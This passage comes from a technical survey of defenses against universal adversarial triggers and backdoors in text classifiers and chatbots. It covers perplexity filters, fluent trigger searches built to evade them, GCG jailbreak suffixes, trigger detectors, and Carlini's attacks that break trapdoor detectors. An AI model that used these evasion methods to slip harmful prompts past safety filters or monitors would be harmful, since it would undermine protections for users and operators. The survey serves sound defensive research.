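The filter left 71% of ordinary reviews untouched and deleted 0.63 words per review on average. Qi and colleagues concluded that these mistaken deletions hardly matter, because accuracy does not fall steadily with the number of deleted words. But accuracy calculated from their counts is about 82% on reviews that lost at least one word, compared with 90% or more on the rest. Reviews with unusual words may be harder to classify even before any words are deleted, which could explain some of this gap.

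Another backdoor used a whole sentence as its trigger, such as "I watched this 3D movie". Against BERT on SST reviews, this attack still succeeded 76% of the time after filtering, even with a threshold of zero. Each word in the sentence helps predict the next, so deleting any one makes the text read worse.

The filter is also slow, because it runs GPT-2 once for every word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports an average of 1.5 seconds per text. It also reports that the filter could not protect classifiers of long film reviews at all. That failure fits the algebra above, though the paper does not test this explanation.

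### A test on universal triggers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tried the filter on universal triggers. Their classifier was RoBERTa-large, tuned with prompts. This method adds a sentence such as "It was ___." to each review, and the label depends on whether the model fills the blank with "good" or "bad". For SST, they tuned the model on only 16 labeled reviews per class.

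Their attacker never sees this classifier and instead runs a gradient-guided trigger search on the original RoBERTa, looking for phrases that make it bad at filling in words missing from Wikipedia text. Many of these phrases look like scraps of web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues suspect that the cause is badly cleaned web pages in RoBERTa's training data. The attacker has three triggers to try on each text, and the attack succeeds if any of them makes the classifier choose any wrong label.

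Xu and colleagues deleted every word whose removal lowered the text's perplexity under GPT2-large, which is equivalent to a threshold of zero. The table shows attack success rates on SST and on HATE, a set of Twitter posts that the model classifies as hate speech or harmless. The attacker searched for some triggers meant to work anywhere and others meant to work in one position relative to the blank.

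| Triggers | SST, before | SST, after | HATE, before | HATE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens, any position | 26.1% | 8.4% | 35.5% | 11.5% |
| Three tokens, set position | 33.4% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 17.2% |
| Five tokens, any position | 57.8% | 17.3% | 44.3% | 19.5% |
| Five tokens, set position | 62.6% | 14.4% | 51.1% | 17.9% |

The filter cut the success of five-token triggers by 40 to 48 points on SST and by 25 to 33 points on HATE. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points on SST and 5.0 on HATE. Without a filter, five random words succeeded 33% of the time on SST and 29% on HATE, more often than the filtered triggers did. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the triggers, because deleting ordinary words also changes some answers.

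This is a good result against an unchanged attack, but on an unusually fragile kind of model. When Xu and colleagues adapted the attack to a conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa, five-token triggers succeeded 12.0% of the time on SST, barely more than the 10.8% for random words. The experiment therefore does not show whether filtering would protect conventional classifiers, where an attacker would have to search for triggers on the classifier itself.

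Although the same filter was made to stop backdoors, it did surprisingly badly against those that Xu and colleagues had planted themselves, which still succeeded 80% of the time on SST and 88% on HATE. One likely reason is that the attacker could try six trigger words on each text and needed only one to get past the filter.

### Triggers that read like English

If the filter keeps words that help to predict each other, the obvious way to evade it is to use a trigger that forms a phrase. The standard search rarely finds such triggers because it chooses each word for its effect on the classifier.

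Song and colleagues used a text generator to produce the trigger. The generator turns a vector of random noise into a short phrase, and most of its phrases resemble English because it was trained on a large collection of real sentences. The attacker puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts and uses projected gradient descent to adjust the noise vector, instead of the word vectors, so that the classifier's loss rises. The noise vector has to stay close to its starting point because the generator produces garbage from vectors unlike those in its training. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points. They scored each resulting phrase by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times the phrase's average GPT-2 loss per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, and kept the phrase with the lowest score.

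The table compares these triggers with those of the standard search on a recurrent network. Without a trigger, the network's accuracy is 89.0% on positive SST reviews and 82.6% on negative ones. Both searches avoided sentiment words.

| Reviews | Fluent trigger | Accuracy, fluent trigger | Accuracy, standard trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "but neither the" | 43.0% | 18.9% |
| Negative | "combined energy efficiency" | 20.0% | 9.1% |
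| Positive | "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative | "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Fluent triggers are weaker, but an attacker can make up for much of the difference by using longer ones. On negative reviews, a fluent trigger of eight words does as much damage as a three-word trigger from the standard search.

How natural the phrases are depends on the measure. On SST, two online grammar checkers found errors in 12.5% and 21.9% of the words in fluent triggers, not much better than the 15.6% and 28.1% for standard triggers. The difference was clearer in natural language inference, where the error rates were 2.1% and 8.3% for fluent triggers and 4.2% and 20.8% for standard ones. GPT-2 also assigned these fluent triggers a higher probability than ordinary text. On SST, the fluent triggers had a GPT-2 loss of 6.7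 to 6.9, or a perplexity of roughly 800 to 900, which is still high. Ignoring fluency in the final selection would have raised the perplexity to about 7,000 and lowered the accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point.

Song and colleagues also asked people to compare a fluent trigger with a standard one, and 78% found the fluent one more natural, while 11% chose the standard one. With the triggers in front of ordinary texts, 61% chose the fluent version and 22% the standard one. When people judged single texts, they called 50% of those with a fluent trigger and 72% of those with a standard trigger unnatural (their TPRs as detectors), along with 14% of untouched texts (their FPR).

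Fluent phrases can also change the correct label, as triggers in fact checking often do. The trigger "he was jailed" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%, but it adds a claim that the premise probably does not support. Such phrases are easy to find even without a search, since the best of 256 random three-word phrases from the generator lowered accuracy to 0.09%.

Arockiaraj and colleagues used a simpler method to find fluent triggers. They kept the standard word-by-word search but allowed only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb-adjective-noun. Their search maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty for the trigger's GPT-2 perplexity. The resulting triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". Such triggers lowered accuracy to 4% on positive SST reviews and 12% on negative ones.

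The grammar probably comes more from the rule about word types than from the penalty, which is 0.00005 times the perplexity. Lowering the perplexity from 1,000 to 100 improves the search's score by only 0.045, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to 5. One search with the penalty but no rule about word types produced "save, crummy, slob". The low accuracies are also due in large part to the sentiment words, which this search allowed.

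Neither Song and colleagues nor Arockiaraj and colleagues ran their triggers through a filter, so their results show that fluent triggers can fool a classifier, but not that such triggers get past a defense.

### LinkPrompt against the filter

Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, did run this test. They used the same kind of prompt-tuned RoBERTa-large as Xu and colleagues and the same search for phrases that make it bad at filling in missing words. To this they added a reward for tokens that follow naturally from one another. For a trigger of $m$ tokens, the search minimizes

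$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{adv}(t) - \frac{\alpha}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The first term is low when the model fills the blank wrongly. The second averages the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The triggers look like menus and headlines, for example "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" and "Drink psychologists Researchers Say Mandatory Testing Is". ChatGPT judged SST reviews with these triggers more natural than reviews with older triggers about 90% of the time. Xu and Wang acknowledge that human judges still found the new triggers lacking in naturalness.

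The next table shows attack success rates before and after filtering. The older triggers are those of the search by Xu and colleagues.

| Triggers | SST, before | SST, after | HATE, before | HATE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, three tokens | 52.2% | 27.8% | 79.1% | 50.1% |
| LinkPrompt, three tokens | 41.2% | 28.7% | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| Older, five tokens | 62.6% | 41.6% | 57.2% | 45.6% |
| LinkPrompt, five tokens | 75.4% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 48.3% |
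| Older, seven tokens | 87.9% | 39.2% | 74.7% | 43.0% |
| LinkPrompt, seven tokens | 62.6% | 63.1% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

The contrast is most striking for seven-token triggers on SST, where the filter cut the success of the older triggers by more than half but left that of LinkPrompt's essentially unchanged. The filter also lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points on SST and 15.9 on HATE, which is a large loss for very little protection.

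However, the unchanged 63% averages two opposite effects. Xu and Wang tested two groups of LinkPrompt triggers, one very successful without a filter and one less successful. On SST, filtering lowered the success rate of the stronger seven-token triggers from 74% to 58% and raised that of the weaker ones from 51% to 68%. A filter can help an attack by deleting words of the review and leaving the trigger in place. This filter also caused many mistakes on clean text, so it probably caused some of the errors counted as successful attacks.

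With five tokens, fluency made no difference on SST, where both kinds of trigger lost 21 points. The stronger group of LinkPrompt triggers lost 54 points, falling from nearly 100% to 46%. This fits a trade-off Xu and Wang describe, in which a higher $\alpha$ generally makes triggers more natural but less effective. So far, no trigger has been both very strong and able to survive filtering.

### Why the two tests disagree

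The filter did much worse in the second paper than in Xu and colleagues' paper, even against the same triggers. In both papers, the older five-token triggers succeeded 62.6% of the time on SST before filtering. After filtering, they succeeded 14.4% of the time in Xu and colleagues' paper and 41.6% in the second.

The threshold alone can't explain why Xu and Wang's filter did worse on both triggers and clean accuracy, so the two filters must differ in some other way. Xu and colleagues deleted every word whose removal lowered the perplexity at all, whereas Xu and Wang deleted a word only if the effect of removing it exceeded a threshold, whose value they don't give. A higher threshold lets more trigger words through, and the backdoor results show that this effect can be large enough to explain the weaker defense. But a higher threshold should also spare more ordinary words, and Xu and Wang's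 filter lowered clean accuracy by three to four times as much.

The trigger's position may explain part of the gap. Xu and Wang always put it after the text, while Xu and colleagues put it before the text in half of their set-ups. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, so a trigger at the front also makes later words harder to predict, which raises the trigger's suspicion score. A trigger at the end has almost no words after it, so this effect is small.

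The loss of clean accuracy needs another explanation. Xu and Wang write that they delete a word if the "impact" of removing it is large enough. If their filter counts large effects in either direction, it also deletes words essential to the text's meaning. That would explain both the lost accuracy and the poor protection, but this is a guess. Chance may also contribute, since models tuned on 16 examples per class are erratic. In Xu and colleagues' results, the success rate of a five-token trigger set on SST had a standard deviation of 22 to 38 points across four prompt templates.

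For these reasons, the comparison between older and fluent triggers within Xu and Wang's experiment is more reliable than any comparison between the two papers. In that experiment, fluency usually helped a trigger survive filtering, with a benefit ranging from zero to about 50 points.

### One phrase for every text

LinkPrompt is only partly adapted to the filter. It optimizes triggers for fluency, not for evading the filter, and it measures fluency with RoBERTa, whereas the filter uses GPT-2. GPT-2 is public, so an attacker could run the filter on every candidate trigger and keep the one that does the most damage after filtering. Such a search might well do better than 63%.

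However, a universal trigger has to work on every text, so no search can make it fit the context of each one. Xu and Wang do not try to make it fit, and their fluency term starts with the second token because nothing is known about what comes before the first. Even a fluent trigger will therefore usually break the flow of the text where it meets the review.

A filter that tests one word at a time is badly suited to finding this break. Removing "Related" from "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" makes the review run into "Articles" instead, so the text reads no better. Removing the whole phrase would make the text read much better, but the filter doesn't test that.

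Qi and colleagues also tested a filter that deletes several words together. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets of deletions and keeps combining and altering those that lower the perplexity most. They dismissed it as slower and no better overall. But against the backdoor with a whole sentence as its trigger, which resembles a fluent universal trigger, it did much better on two of the three datasets. For BERT on AG News, the attack succeeded 37% of the time after ordinary filtering and 9% after the genetic algorithm. On a set of offensive tweets, the figures were 59% and 16%. On SST, they were 76% and 71%. The genetic algorithm reduced clean accuracy on AG News by 3.0 points, compared with 1.1 for ordinary filtering.

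Testing only runs of neighboring words would take less computation. A 24-word text has 164 runs of one to eight words, so this version would still need about seven times as many passes through GPT-2 as the ordinary filter. None of these papers tests this version on fluent universal triggers, and it might delete many harmless asides and quotations.

### Optimized prompts for large language models

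In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) later tested perplexity filters against suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. The suffixes were 20 tokens long and came from GCG, a gradient-guided search. One filter scored the whole prompt and another scored it in ten-token windows. Both caught nearly every suffix. When the researchers added perplexity to the attack's objective, most of the new suffixes passed the first filter but only 20% passed the second, and the new suffixes worked hardly better than no suffix. The filters also flagged nearly one in ten ordinary prompts.

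Perplexity filters are less effective against newer attacks. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes universal suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG's, and filters tuned to catch GCG miss them. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), a filter that discarded the 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity let through 213 GCG prompts and at least 1,038 from each of three more fluent attacks. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes detecting such prompts by tracking how entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, changes along the text.

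## General-purpose detectors and detectors trained on known triggers

Perplexity filters score a text by its wording. Other detectors measure how the classifier's output responds to the text, check the spelling, or measure how much the meaning depends on a few words. Researchers built most of these for other kinds of attack, often on images. If they also detected universal triggers, a defender would not need to know any triggers in advance. Alternatively, the defender can run the trigger search and train a detector on the triggers it finds.

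Le and colleagues compared their own defense, DARCY, with five detectors of these types in a paper first released as *Detecting Universal Trigger's Adversarial Attack with Honeypot* (2020). They used the standard trigger search and the rank-skipping search, but no search that optimized triggers to evade any of the five detectors.

### Prediction uncertainty

The detector that Le and colleagues call OOD, for "out of distribution", relies on the idea that a classifier should be unsure about inputs unlike its training data. It takes the probability $p_y$ that the classifier gives to each class $y$ and computes the entropy:

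$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$$

A text counts as attacked when the classifier's prediction for it has high entropy. With two classes, the entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%, and falls to 0.06 when it gives one class 99%.

A trigger search raises the probability of the wrong target class as far as it can. Once that probability passes one half, every further increase lowers the entropy of the classifier's output. High entropy can therefore reveal only weak triggers, which leave the prediction uncertain.

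Le and colleagues cite *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) for this method, but Smith and Gal argue against relying on entropy. In their tests on photographs of cats and dogs, using an ordinary network's entropy to detect attacked images gave an AUC of only 30% to 50%, because the network was often more confident about attacked images than about real ones.

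Smith and Gal had more success with mutual information, which measures how much a network disagrees with itself. They ran the network 20 times on each image, each time with a random part of it switched off (a technique called dropout), and computed

$$I = H\left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i \right] - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} H[p_i]$$

where $p_i$ is the set of class probabilities from run $i$ and $T$ the number of runs. If every run is split evenly between cat and dog, the two terms cancel and $I$ is zero, since the image is merely ambiguous. If half the runs are sure of a cat and half of a dog, $I$ is high. This measure gave an AUC of 53% to 73%. It might do better than entropy on triggers too, but Le and colleagues tested only entropy.

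An attacker can still evade detection with a trigger that makes the averaged prediction confident. This lowers the prediction's entropy and also the mutual information, which can never exceed that entropy. Carlini and Wagner broke a related dropout detector for handwritten digits. It caught 75% of the images from their unchanged attack and 60% after they first tried to adapt the attack. They then optimized each image against many random dropout versions of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded.

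### Distances between texts

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how a data point's neighbors are spread around it. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance from a point takes in four times as many neighbors, and in a solid block eight times as many, so the rate of growth reveals the number of dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbors:

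$$\text{LID} \approx \frac{k}{\log(r_k / r_1) + \log(r_k / r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k / r_k)}$$

If all the neighbors are about as far away as the farthest one, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high.

Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every pixel, which pushes the image off the low-dimensional surface where real images lie. Their detector measures LID at every layer of the network, using 20 neighbors from a random batch of 100 examples. It then learns to separate attacked images from ordinary and randomly noisy ones, so the defender needs attacked examples for training.

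A trigger leaves the original words unchanged and moves every text towards the target class. If the attacked texts end up among ordinary texts of that class, their neighborhoods may look ordinary too.

LID also has trouble detecting attacks on images that make the classifier confidently wrong. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, trained detectors on the same attack they used for testing. On small color photographs, the detection rate was 89% when the attack barely fooled the classifier and 43% when it was designed to cause a confident mistake. Training on a mixture of confidence levels lowered detection rates, which stayed below 45% throughout. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also reports that LID misses confident attacks, even when they aren't designed to evade it, and notes that its inventors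 did not intend it as a defense. This is a bad sign for text, because a trigger search need not stop when the model's answer is barely wrong.

### Spelling and meaning

The misspelling detector uses ScRNN, a recurrent network that corrects misspelled words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. It predicts the intended word from this representation and the surrounding words. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) placed an improved version in front of BERT. Changing one character per review had cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recognizer restored it to 75%.

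Most triggers contain no misspellings for the recognizer to correct. "Zoning" and "tapping", for example, are ordinary words. A name such as "fiennes" may be missing from the recognizer's vocabulary, but so are many words in harmless reviews. In Pruthi and colleagues' data, about 5% of the words in the test reviews did not occur in the training reviews, or about one word in a 19-word review.

The meaning detector uses the encoder described in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (USE, 2018), which turns sentences into vectors so that a program can measure how similar they are. The detector removes the first few suspicious words from a text and measures how much the text's vector changes. Removing a string of unrelated words might change it noticeably, but so might removing the opening words of an ordinary review. If "first" refers to position in the text, the detector also depends on the attacker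 putting the trigger at the front.

Triggers may change the vector very little. Peng and colleagues added the hostile phrase "crap generic depiction" to the end of a sentence about a Steven Soderbergh film, and USE still scored the two versions as 0.92 similar. For triggers from IndisUAT, the search built to evade DARCY, the average similarity was 0.85 to 0.93, depending on the classifier and test set. Peng and colleagues concluded that semantic detectors would struggle with these triggers, but they did not test one. A detector could still catch a trigger at a similarity of 0.9 if removing ordinary words usually changes the vector less.

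### Training on the defender's own attacks

The self-attack detector, SelfATK, is the only one of the five designed for universal triggers. The defender runs the trigger search against their own classifier several times and trains a network to recognize texts that contain the resulting triggers. A defender can also retrain the classifier on the same kind of triggers, so that it labels attacked texts correctly instead of flagging them.

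A detector trained on triggers from the defender's own search may simply memorize their words, in which case it will catch an attacker's trigger only if the attacker's search found the same words. If it learns what triggers have in common, such as unrelated words at the start of a text, it may also recognize triggers that the defender's search missed.

### How the five detectors scored

Against the unchanged attack, most general-purpose detectors scored close to chance on recurrent networks and BERT. Uncertainty and LID did better on convolutional networks. This may be because these networks keep only their strongest response to each pattern, so the same trigger may produce similar activations in every text. The self-attack detector did about as well as DARCY on three of the four test sets, but its average AUC on SST was only about 75%.

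The next table shows the AUC of each detector against the rank-skipping search, which ignored the best 20 candidate words at each step.

| Test set | Classifier | Uncertainty | LID | Misspelling | Meaning | Self-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | RNN | 52.5% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 62.9% | 92.3% |
| MR | BERT | 35.6% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 53.1% | 97.5% |
| SJ | RNN | 34.5% | 50.7% | 57.6% | 70.7% | 80.7% |
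| SJ | BERT | 21.9% | 62.2% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 96.8% |
| SST | RNN | 50.6% | 49.9% | 53.8% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| SST | BERT | 31.3% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 51.0% | 91.1% |
| AG News | RNN | 40.5% | 54.3% | 56.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| AG News | BERT | 26.9% | 48.3% | 54.4% | 60.0% | 92.0% |

The uncertainty scores for BERT perform well below chance, as one would expect if triggers make the classifier more confident. Flagging texts with low entropy instead would raise the AUC to between 64% and 78%. But an attacker could then choose a trigger that leaves the classifier only moderately confident.

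The meaning detector was the best of the general-purpose methods in most of these tests. In its strongest result, on AG News with a recurrent network, it caught 90.5% of attacked texts but flagged 22.7% of ordinary ones. At those rates, if one text in 1,000 carried a trigger, fewer than one in 200 flagged texts would contain one. In the other tests, the general-purpose detectors flagged between 19% and 75% of ordinary texts.

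The self-attack detector raised far fewer false alarms, with an FPR of 0.1% to 8.0%. At its best, on AG News with BERT, it caught 84.0% of attacked texts with an FPR of 0.1%. In that setting, nearly half of its alarms would be real at the same rate of attack.

On convolutional networks, rank skipping cut this detector's TPR from 94.1% to 40.0% on MR and from 67.8% to 23.8% on SST. On BERT, the TPR rose on MR and SST but fell from 97.9% to 94.0% on SJ and from 99.6% to 84.0% on AG News. Le and colleagues do not explain why the detector did better on BERT. It may have learned general signs of a trigger there instead of particular words. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each figure may average as few as three runs.

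### Are there too many triggers in SST?

Le and colleagues attribute the self-attack detector's weak results on SST to artifacts, which are accidental links between words and labels that a trigger can exploit. They write that SST contains many more of these artifacts and that the detector does not necessarily cover them all.

The results support the idea that the detector's own attacks miss many triggers. If those attacks had found nearly all of them, ignoring the top 20 candidates would have made little difference. Instead, the true positive rate on the convolutional network fell by 44 points on SST and 54 on MR. On MR, the defender's search had found the triggers that the standard attack would find, but it had missed others that also work.

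The evidence that SST is unusual is weaker. The detector caught 82.5% of rank-skipping attacks on SST when the classifier was BERT, but 35.9% when it was the recurrent network. Artifacts in the data should affect every classifier trained on it, so the number of artifacts can't explain that gap on its own.

The threshold may explain part of the poor result. With the recurrent network on SST, the detector wrongly flagged only 3.7% of ordinary texts. Its AUC, like DARCY's, seems to reflect a single threshold, so a less strict one might have caught many more triggers while keeping false alarms acceptably low.

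Le and colleagues did not count the artifacts in each test set or report how the true positive rate changes with the number of self-attacks. If their explanation is right, more self-attacks should steadily improve detection on SST.

### Finding and masking the words responsible

A defender could find the words that caused the bad output and hide only those, instead of rejecting the whole flagged text. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues built such a defense for chatbots, where a trigger provokes a toxic reply instead of a wrong label, in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022).

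The defense checks the chatbot's reply with a toxicity classifier, Toxic-bert. If the classifier labels the reply toxic, an attribution method, which estimates how much each input word contributed to an output, finds the word in the reply that contributed most to that label. Another attribution method then finds the word in the user's message that contributed most to generating it. The defense masks the word in the user's message, and the chatbot writes a new reply. If the new reply is still toxic, the process repeats and masks more words.

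Mehrabi and colleagues tested this on 100 conversations with DialoGPT, a small dialogue model. One attack used the standard search to find six-token triggers. Another gave a one-word trigger to a second copy of the chatbot, had it write ten natural-looking messages, and sent the most toxic one. These messages had a perplexity of about 160, compared with 39 for ordinary conversation and ten million for standard triggers, so they would be much harder to detect with a perplexity filter. Human judges found that the attacks produced toxic replies in about 20% of conversations.

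The defense removed every toxic reply, usually by masking a single word. Masking only the trigger removed 71% of the toxic replies for the standard search and 75% for the natural-looking attack. It leaves in place other words in the message that can also provoke toxicity.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the defense keeps masking words until Toxic-bert classifies the reply as non-toxic, and Toxic-bert also scored the results. In a larger test with GPT-2 and 100,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, one round of masking cut the number of toxic replies by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by only 31% and 23% according to two other classifiers. When Mehrabi and colleagues wrote attacks by hand, about 10% succeeded, and one round of masking removed 70% of the resulting toxic replies.

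Mehrabi and colleagues did not test an attacker who searched for messages that get past the masking. They did vary the toxicity classifier the attacker used to choose messages, and the defense still scored 100% as measured by Toxic-bert. Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three classifiers, so an attacker could look for replies that people find offensive but Toxic-bert accepts. They also expect the method to fail when no single word makes a reply toxic.

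The method is harder to apply to text classifiers. A defender can recognize a toxic reply and start looking for its cause, but the label "positive" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Attribution could still show which words decided the label, but in a review without a trigger those words may be "superb" and "moving", and masking them would remove the evidence for the correct label.

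## Trapdoors in image classifiers and the attacks that broke them

A detector trained on the defender's own attacks works only if the defender can guess which triggers an attacker will find. A trapdoor makes guessing easier because the defender chooses in advance where the attacker's search should end. The idea comes from image recognition, where Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, trained classifiers with a deliberate weakness that an attack would find more easily than natural weaknesses. They then watched for images that exploited it. They compared this to a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to lure intruders.

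### Planting a trapdoor and recognizing its victims

A trapdoor is a faint pattern that makes the classifier give one particular class, whatever the rest of the image shows. A defender who wants to stop attackers from passing off other images as cats plants a trapdoor that leads to "cat". Protecting every class takes one trapdoor per class. Shan and colleagues used small squares of random noise, either a single one or five scattered across the image, and blended them into training images:

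$$x'_i = (1 - m_i)\, x_i + m_i\, \delta_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the original value of pixel $i$, $\delta_i$ the value of the pattern there, and $m_i$ the strength of the blend, usually 0.1 inside the squares and 0 everywhere else. The classifier then trains on ordinary and altered images together:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(y, f_\theta(x)) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f_\theta(x + \Delta))$$

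The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The second trains it to output the protected class $\tilde{y}$ whenever the pattern $\Delta$ is present, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Attackers plant backdoors in the same way, but here the model's owner does it. The trapdoors worked on at least 97% of images.

The defender next records what the trapdoor does inside the network. Let $g(x)$ be the list of neuron activations in the layer just before the classifier computes its class probabilities. The neuron signature of the trapdoor is the average of these activations over many images that contain the pattern:

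$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ g(x + \Delta) \right]$$

When a new image arrives, the classifier assigns it a class, and the detector compares the image's activations with the signature for that class. It flags the image if

$$\cos(g(x), S_\Delta) = \frac{g(x) \cdot S_\Delta}{\|g(x)\| \, \|S_\Delta\|} > \phi$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of activations are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The defender measures the similarity for ordinary images and sets the threshold $\phi$ so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, exceeds it.

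The method relies on attacks reaching the trapdoor. An attack on an image follows the gradient towards the target class, and the trapdoor should offer a shorter route there than any natural weakness. The activations of attacked images did closely resemble the signature. In a classifier without a trapdoor, the same comparison showed no clear difference between attacked and ordinary images.

Shan and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attack whose activations resemble the trapdoor's will succeed. The defense depends on the converse, that every successful attack produces such activations. They acknowledge that they did not prove this and rely on experiments instead.

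### Results against unchanged and adapted attacks

The experiments covered handwritten digits, traffic signs, small photographs of objects, and faces. With every class protected and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the detector flagged between 94% and 100% of the images from six standard attacks. The trapdoors lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. An FPR of 5% is high for practical use, though, because real attacks are rare.

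Trapdoors did especially well against attacks that make the classifier confidently wrong, which the local intrinsic dimensionality detector misses. When Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of one attack, that detector's TPR fell below 2%, while the trapdoor detector still caught at least 97%. They suggest that an attack optimized for high confidence is less likely to stop at a minor natural weakness and more likely to converge on the trapdoor. This is encouraging for text, since a trigger search also tries to make the target class as likely as possible.

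Shan and colleagues then tested attacks adapted to the defense. In one, an attacker who knew the exact trapdoor pattern retrained a copy of the classifier to ignore it, then built attacks on that copy. The detector caught only 7% of these attacks on traffic signs, but they fooled the protected classifier at most 6.7% of the time. Even attacks built on the clean model from before the trapdoor was added succeeded no more than 3% of the time. Adding the trapdoor had apparently changed the classifier so much that attacks no longer transferred. When an attacker instead trained a substitute by querying the protected classifier, the substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught over 95% of the resulting attacks.

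Another approach was to search in very small steps, which made an attack more likely to find a natural weakness before it reached the trapdoor. On traffic signs, this lowered the detection rate from 97% to 81%. Increasing the share of training images that carried the pattern from 10% to 30% brought the rate back up to 92%.

### Carlini's break

None of these attacks seriously threatened the defense, but Shan and colleagues also gave an outsider, Nicholas Carlini, early access to their code, and he produced a better attack in two and a half hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes his work. His main attack assumes full access to the classifier and knowledge of the signature, so the attacker can compute how every small change to an image affects both the classifier's output and the similarity score.

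Carlini began with the most common method, which is to optimize both goals at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(y, f(x+\delta)) - \lambda \cos(g(x+\delta), S_\Delta)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\delta$ is the change to the image, which has to stay within the limit $\epsilon$ that Shan and colleagues set. The first term rewards a wrong answer, and the second penalizes resemblance to the trapdoor. The attack lowered the detector's AUC to 46%, slightly worse than chance. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him.

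The weakness of a combined objective is that the attack can spend its limited changes on the wrong goal, for example by making an image ever less suspicious while the classifier still labels it correctly. Carlini's improved attack therefore works on one goal at a time. If the classifier is already wrong, the next step lowers the similarity to the signature. If the classifier is still right, the next step raises its loss, but only in a direction that leaves the similarity alone:

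$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta \left( g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2} \, g_d \right)$$

Here, $g_x$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss, $g_d$ is the gradient of the similarity, and $\eta$ is the step size. The subtraction removes the part of the step that would change the similarity, so progress on one goal doesn't undo progress on the other. The detector's AUC fell to 2%, and it caught no attacked images at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary images.

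Keeping the signature secret does not help much. If standard attacks all fall into the trapdoor, an attacker can run many of them and average the resulting activations to estimate the signature. This estimate should be more accurate when the trapdoor catches attacks more reliably. Carlini reports that this attack also breaks the defense, and it needs no access to the detector.

The break was partial because Carlini tested only the original defense, not the version that Shan and colleagues had amended in response. The amended detector compares only a small random sample of neurons, which the defender can easily redraw at any time. In Shan and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the attack with a known signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the original detector and 40% of the time when the detector used 5% of the neurons. Adding several trapdoors per class to the random sampling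 reduced the success rate of the attack with an estimated signature to below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and agreed that both attacks had effectively broken the original defense.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, soon broke the amended defense. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), they developed the one-goal-at-a-time method into a general attack and ran it on a version of the defense with random neuron sampling. On small photographs, with no pixel changed by more than 1% of its range and a false positive rate of 5%, every attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection. More than 90% still succeeded when the detection threshold was strict enough to flag half of all ordinary images. Shan and colleagues checked the attacked images and confirmed that they evaded the detector.

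### Matching ordinary inputs

An AUC of 2% means that Carlini's images nearly always resembled the trapdoor less than ordinary images do, so a defender could flag unusually low similarity as well as unusually high similarity. An attacker would then have to aim for a normal score.

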